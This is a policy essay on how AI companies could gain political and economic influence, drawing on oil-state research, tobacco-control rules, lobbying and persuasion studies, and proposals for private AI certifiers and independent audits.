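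The income workers lost would not necessarily go to the owners of AI. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett, who points out that when labor becomes abundant, the owners of whatever is still scarce, perhaps land or electricity, can take a growing share of output. If several companies sold equally good AI workers, competition could push the price of those workers close to the cost of running them, and landlords and power companies might gain more than AI developers.

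### Would governments come to depend on AI companies?

Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to the same Fortune report. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Governors' hopes of winning some of this construction add to the company's structural power over them. But large commitments also make a company more dependent on officials, because it needs building permits and grid connections and may have to pay for computing even if those approvals and connections are late.

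The fall in technology shares after the November 2026 elections shows how much investors thought politics could matter. On November 5, two days after the vote, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

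Investors seem to have worried more about data center construction than about rules for AI models. Shares in the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia fell 17% and 9%, while shares in Alphabet, which develops frontier models and could face new rules, fell only 2.2%. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity expected in 2028.

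The sell-off may have had causes other than the election. Interest rates had risen since late summer, investors were already questioning whether AI spending would pay off, and the Nasdaq had been falling since its record high on October 6. Shares had also risen broadly the day after the vote, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), although data center companies' shares fell that day.

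The recovery was uneven. By November 11, the broader S&P 500 had regained nearly everything it lost, as Choe reported in *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was*. But the Nasdaq ended November down 3.8% even after rising 8.2% in six trading days, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). Before that rise, the Nasdaq must have been about 11% below its end-of-October level.

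Even if the election caused the whole fall, the cost investors expected from severe restrictions would depend on how much the vote raised the chance of them. If it raised the chance by 25 percentage points, a $2.5 trillion loss implies an expected cost to the companies of $10 trillion. If it raised the chance by 50 points, the implied cost is $5 trillion. Neither figure would measure the cost to the public, because share prices leave out any benefit of the restrictions, such as lower electricity bills or fewer accidents.

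A market fall also does not prove that officials softened any policy to avoid another one, although they have reasons to fear one. NPR describes AI as a big driver of US growth, which reached an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, and many Americans own AI shares through their retirement accounts. But two weeks after the fall, Representative Lori Trahan published a plan that would let states keep stricter AI rules, which the industry had opposed. One member's plan is limited evidence, and the fall may have had more effect on governors deciding whether to approve data centers.

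Governments could also come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to use it in their armies, police forces and offices because it would be cheaper and because rival countries would do the same. Whether this would strengthen AI companies depends partly on how many suppliers a government has. A tax agency that could run on only one company's model would have to take that company's threats seriously, but it could switch if three similar models were available. Governments can also coerce their suppliers, as the Commerce Department did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic.

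### Would citizens lose their bargaining power?

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need may do even more than elections to keep governments responsive. If AI did the work, people could still vote, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or agency would choose the cheaper or better worker, and those that refused to use AI would fall behind competitors.

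Kulveit and colleagues also expect people's loss of influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect living standards, but people would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer depend on them.

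Drago and Laine similarly argue that powerful organizations invest in people who either bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. They predict that companies will first stop hiring junior office staff and then replace each level of management from the bottom up. A government funded by AI companies would gain little revenue from educating future workers, so it would have less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", economists' explanation for why many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor citizens.

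They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied on average 11.5% of government revenue in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

The tax base could shift from workers towards owners of capital. Suppose workers earn 60% of national income and pay 30% of their earnings in tax, while owners of capital earn the other 40% and pay 20%. Workers then supply 69% of tax revenue. If the workers' share of income falls to 30%, they supply only 39%, and total revenue drops by about 12% unless the economy grows or tax rates change. The government would depend more on the owners of capital but would also have a strong reason to tax them more.

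*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. On this view, waiting is dangerous because AI companies could become harder to tax just as taxing them becomes more necessary.

### What can oil states show?

An oil state, like the AI-funded governments in these forecasts, can earn most of its money without relying on many workers or taxpayers. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. There are real data on them, but the data concern oil and support only part of the argument.

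Oil income does not have the same effect on every autocracy. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The token tax paper is therefore misleading when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty".

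Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that the threat of revolt may not protect citizens for long, because AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts easy to prevent. The oil data can't test that part of their argument.

The best evidence on democracies is more reassuring. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and estimated how resource income, as a share of the economy, affected a country's chance of being a democracy the following year. Greater dependence on resource income had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. It did make autocracies less likely to become democratic, and this effect accumulated over time.

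Wiens and colleagues suggest that democracies resist the resource curse when voters can already monitor and remove leaders before oil money arrives. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per resident. According to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*, a huge oil discovery has not transformed politics in Guyana, a less secure democracy, in the way the curse predicts. The finding on autocracies is less disputed. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

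These results weaken the claim that AI income alone would undermine an established democracy, but they do not rule it out. Wiens and colleagues' data contain only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, so a modest effect could be hard to detect. Oil states also need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that could replace these people too, and no such government has existed.

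### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens, and their reaction can change what companies build and what governments allow. Social conflict could therefore slow or reverse the trend.

The 2026 elections give this objection some support, since voters turned against data centers well before AI had replaced most workers. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organize, and they argue that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another and make resistance harder. Their forecast also concerns a later period, when strikes and tax revolts would be much less effective. Successful resistance now would be evidence against the forecast mainly if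 people used it to secure rights or institutions that still worked later.

Drago and Laine also caution that regulation, unions and skeptical managers could slow automation. They accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they think incentives usually prevail in the long run.

A participant in *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. They argue that AI able to run the whole economy would already be beyond human control, so they have trouble worrying about job replacement. If that is right, the AI's owners would not gain lasting political power either. The disagreement is partly about timing, because owners could still gain a great deal of influence in the years before anyone lost control.

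### Can AI make influence cheaper?

An early test of AI as a lobbyist had modest results. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether an OpenAI model could use summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies to judge whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9%, so the model's advantage was about 20 cases. An OpenAI model that was only slightly older was right in 52.2%.

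Nay then had the model write letters to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill that would let the government negotiate drug prices, which the company's lobbyist would not have wanted. Nay added instructions to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader goals. The next letter asked officials to take research and manufacturing costs into account when negotiating prices. Current models are far more capable, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

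Officials had trouble with automated messages even before modern chatbots. Nay cites a 2019 study in which Max Weiss used a computer to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website. People who later tried to tell such comments from human ones did no better than chance. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in the 2017 dispute over net neutrality. One college student submitted another 7.7 million on the other side. Automation helped both the industry and its opponents, and it made the comments almost useless as a measure of public opinion.

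To test whether AI can change people's minds, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

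This is bad for public debate, but it does not clearly favor frontier developers. If special training matters more than a model's size, an advocacy group can get much of the benefit from a smaller, cheaper model. The study participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a voter can close the window and a legislator will often hear from the other side.

In the contest model, cheaper influence helps the richer side only if that side gets better AI tools than its opponents. An industry with nine times as much at stake as its opponents wins 90% of the time, and this doesn't change if AI makes every dollar nine times as effective for both sides. The industry's chance of winning falls to 50% if only its opponents use the AI and rises to about 99% if only the industry does. Companies that keep their best models to themselves would therefore have an advantage, and public access would remove most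 of it.

Nay thought cheaper lobbying could help nonprofits and individual citizens more than wealthy organizations. AI could explain to a voter how a long bill would affect her and draft a letter in minutes, so more people might think taking part is worth the effort. A small advocacy group could write amendments that once required a team of lawyers. But AI can't give everyone a meeting with a senator, and Nay noted that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write.

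Regulators could use the same tools to check a company's technical claims or sort through thousands of comments. This would make them less dependent on industry experts, but they could become dependent on the company they were regulating if it also supplied the model.

### Could competition spread the gains?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. A developer can charge a high price only while competitors can't do the same work, so customers keep more of the gain as competitors catch up.

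Revenue has grown despite falling prices, however. Anthropic's rose about twelvefold in a year because customers bought far more AI and paid for newer abilities. If customers always want the best model, a company that stays slightly ahead could remain very rich even though last year's models cost almost nothing.

Models that anyone can download limit what leading AI companies can charge. Vipra and Korinek consider them a partial remedy for concentration, but warn that they also increase safety risks and the potential for abuse. They add that a concentrated market could make AI safer in one respect, since developers under less competitive pressure can spend more time on safety research. A government that wants to reduce both concentration and misuse may therefore face a difficult choice about how freely to let companies release powerful models.

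Rival companies can also limit one another's influence, as Nvidia and Anthropic do when they lobby on opposite sides of export controls. Rivalry protects the public less when companies share an interest, and nearly all of them would benefit from faster permits for data centers.

The AI industry's wealth can also provoke opposition, as its campaign spending did in 2026. But more people may come to share in that wealth, and Americans who own AI shares through a pension or retirement account have some reason to want the companies to do well. They may still support a rule that lowers the value of those shares if it protects their jobs, so wider ownership would not guarantee the companies political support.

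## What can limit industry influence without losing industry knowledge?

AI developers have information that regulators need, such as the results of internal safety tests, failures their engineers have noticed and the abilities of unreleased models. Officials who avoid developers are likely to require useless tests and miss real dangers. But developers may share only the facts that suit the industry with officials who depend on them.

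Boeing spent decades lobbying for the right to certify its own work. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, because safety problems went undetected. But von Knebel also thinks regulators can't do without companies' expertise, so the practical question is how to get it at the least risk.

### Making influence visible

US lobbying reports could include each company's position, the officials it met and the amount it spent on each subject. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency to counter the influence of lobbying, donations and public relations campaigns. Disclosure doesn't stop a company from making its case, so regulators lose little information. It also helps opponents learn about the company's arguments and respond to them. But researchers know more about what lobbying reports leave out than about whether fuller reports would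 change policy.

Publishing lobbyists' drafts and their contacts with legislators can reveal whose words end up in a law. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packaging by three years. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that the country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that these members had copied lobbyists' justifications into the bill's explanatory notes. If legislators had to attach such documents when they introduced a bill, their colleagues could check the lobbyists' claims before voting.

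Peru's communications regulator and its energy and mining regulator publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. This makes it harder for them to adopt a company's request without giving a reason, though the reason they give may not be the real one.

### Building knowledge outside the companies

Technical staff inside government are the most direct remedy for information capture, because they can repeat a company's test or notice what the company left out. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office all employ such experts. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a single AI regulator but accepts that the British and American institutes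 have hired capable people. He is more worried about funding. The US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips often has bipartisan support, yet Congress has left it with too little money and outdated computer systems. Political leaders can also redirect the experts they have, as the US government did in 2025 when it shifted CAISI toward standards and innovation.

An official who hopes to join a company may treat it gently, so von Knebel recommends a waiting period of at least two years before officials can work for companies they oversaw. Evidence that this happens is mixed. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for being strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. A long wait would weaken the temptation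 to be lenient, but it could also discourage experts from entering government. This drawback may be especially serious in AI, where an engineer's knowledge can become outdated within two years.

To counter academic capture, Wei and colleagues recommend research funding from outside the industry, along with access to computing power and data. Money alone would not be enough, because a scientist with a public grant still can't study a company's unreleased model without the company's permission. Donors outside the industry are not always neutral either, as the dispute over foundations that fund warnings about AI shows.

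Public-interest groups often can't afford to take part in rulemaking. The Canada Energy Regulator pays some nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and attend hearings. In the contest model, an industry with a stake of 9 wins 90% of the time against opponents with a stake of 1. If a government grant raises the opponents' spending from 0.09 to 1, the industry's best response is to raise its own spending from 0.81 to 2, and its chance of winning falls to 67%. The grant helps the opponents, but the industry's extra spending offsets much of its effect.

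Who is appointed to advisory groups also matters. Von Knebel reports that the EU's expert group on AI ethics included only four ethicists among its 52 members, and that it dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. Grants to attend hearings would not have changed that imbalance.

### Why the United States can't simply cap election spending

A limit on election spending would address both super PACs' spending and the fear it can create among legislators. But the First Amendment, which protects free speech, rules out most such limits in the United States. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on independent campaign spending. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it extended that protection to corporations, reasoning that spending without a candidate's cooperation does not corrupt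 the candidate. A federal appeals court then struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible.

Only a constitutional amendment or a later Supreme Court ruling could reverse these decisions. But *Citizens United* also upheld disclosure rules, so Congress could require political groups to name more of their donors. It could also offer public money to candidates who voluntarily accept limits. Neither measure would stop a company from spending $10 million against a legislator, though public funding could help the legislator respond.

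### The tobacco treaty's rules on contact

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty goes much further in separating officials from an industry. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests, "in accordance with national law". The guidelines for applying it start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

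Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Governments should reject voluntary codes that companies offer as a substitute for law, as well as any legislation that companies help draft. They should keep industry employees off the committees that set tobacco policy and refuse the industry's gifts. They should also ban its political donations or require full disclosure, as far as their constitutions allow.

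The guidelines still let regulators get information from companies without giving those companies a role in deciding what to do about it. Under the guidelines, governments should require companies to report regularly on their production, revenue, marketing, lobbying and donations, and should penalize those that provide false information.

Few countries apply most of this. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that they had implemented an average of 16%, or about four each. Two-thirds of the countries had reported taking some action. Most of the measures in place came from older rules on conflicts of interest, campaign finance and lobbying. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, so a tobacco company could take its case to the finance ministry instead. The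 study may have missed some measures because it relied on incomplete government reports, but it also gave full credit for partial ones.

Recent evidence is not much better. In Assunta's 2025 index, tobacco industry interference had worsened in 46 of the 90 countries with earlier scores and improved in 34. Only nine countries had put Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws. Uganda is one of them, yet a parliamentary committee there invited British American Tobacco's local subsidiary to comment on tobacco taxes. The index is not neutral, because civil society groups that favor tobacco control score the countries.

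Even strong protection can weaken quickly. New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd in the Global Tobacco Interference Index between 2023 and 2025, partly because it repealed a law meant to create a smoke-free generation, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*. In *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 17 Indian states that had adopted Article 5.3 policies and described implementation as "far from desired".

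It is harder to show that Article 5.3 improves policy where countries do apply it. A comparison of 30 countries, *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, found that countries with more industry interference tended to have weaker tobacco control and more smoking. But a government that already cares about smoking may keep the industry at a distance and also pass stricter laws. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone*, describe the evidence that Article 5.3 works at national level as limited. They think the treaty has succeeded mainly in spreading the idea that tobacco companies have a conflict of interest, while practical rules have lagged behind. Many officials find those rules hard to reconcile with their usual duty to consult everyone a policy affects.

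### Is AI enough like tobacco?

The central principle of Article 5.3 does not fit AI well. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and scientists can measure the harm without the manufacturers' help. AI has large benefits as well as risks, and the companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. Some developers also want binding rules. A ban on companies helping to draft legislation would have kept Anthropic's proposed bill out of Congress, along with any useful ideas in it. Banning voluntary codes would also have ruled out the EU's code of practice, which helps companies comply with a law and does not replace it.

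Narrower parts of the tobacco model could apply to AI. Governments could require developers to report test results, and could disclose officials' meetings with them. They could also bar developers' employees from voting on rules while still letting them testify. The experience with tobacco also suggests that rules on contact with industry should cover the whole government. If they covered only an AI agency, developers could go to the commerce or defense department, which might give more weight to investment or military strength.

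### The case against a single strong regulator

Ball argues that a central AI agency would face pressure from many groups besides AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lose business to AI, and each group could lobby the agency to protect its income. For example, the agency might require licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their own work. Such a rule could look like human oversight while mainly protecting jobs. Ball thinks that a technical agency would make these conflicts easier to hide, and that elected legislators should settle them openly.

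A regulator can also abuse its power. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force companies to build secret access into their products, or punish those that fall out of political favor. A less trustworthy government could also inherit a reporting system that its predecessor built in good faith. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review of major decisions, and an expiry date for the agency's powers unless legislators renew them.

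These are good reasons to limit an agency's powers, but less convincing reasons to have no agency. In 2026, the Commerce Department could already impose export controls on Anthropic even though it was not an AI regulator. A law that defined when officials may act and gave companies a quick appeal might protect developers better than current law does.

### Private certifiers

Ball proposes instead that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from ordinary injury or property lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. They would lose this protection if they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and they would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model.

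Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when criminals use it for fraud. He expects competition among certifiers to keep costs down and produce better oversight methods. The idea builds on a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

The obvious danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would then lose its legal protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year but has a 1% annual chance of losing its license. The threat would outweigh the saving only if losing protection would cost the developer more than

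$20 million / 0.01 = $2 billion.

A company that could face huge lawsuits might take that seriously, but it would lose much less if it could quickly move to another certifier. Officials might also hesitate to revoke the license of a certifier that covered most of the industry.

The threat of revocation also does not remove the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay the bodies that judge them. Ball proposes limits on certifiers' financial ties and on how many of their staff may come from the industry, and suggests that philanthropists might fund some certifiers. Wei and colleagues list influence over private auditors and standards bodies as a form of capture, and recommend funding from outside the industry.

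Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received fixed fees from a central fund and faced random checks of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution. Measuring emissions is much easier than judging an AI model, but the experiment suggests that private auditing can work if companies don't choose their auditors or control their pay.

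### What have governments adopted for AI?

No government appears to have adopted contact rules like Article 5.3 for AI companies. Illinois has gone furthest on audits, with rules meant to keep auditors independent. But developers will choose their auditors, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness. The audits don't begin until 2028, so there are no results yet.

Large developers must fund New York's new AI office, so they can't punish it for a strict decision by withholding money, the way a company can drop a private auditor. The office could still come to depend on a few companies staying in the state for its funding.

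In 2025, California considered SB 813, a bill to create a system of private certifiers much like Ball's, but did not pass it that year. The FRONTIER Act, which is stalled in Congress, would also rely on licensed private assessors, but large developers could not opt out.

Canada has put more weight on gaining expertise than on staying independent of industry. Its government plans to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service through an exchange program. Whether this strengthens oversight will depend partly on the rules on their later jobs and on whether permanent staff learn from them before they leave.

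Birhane and colleagues point out that safeguards are hardest to adopt once an industry has great influence, because the officials who would have to approve them may not want them. They recommend public campaigns and organizing instead, but acknowledge that similar efforts against tobacco, drug and oil companies often fell short.
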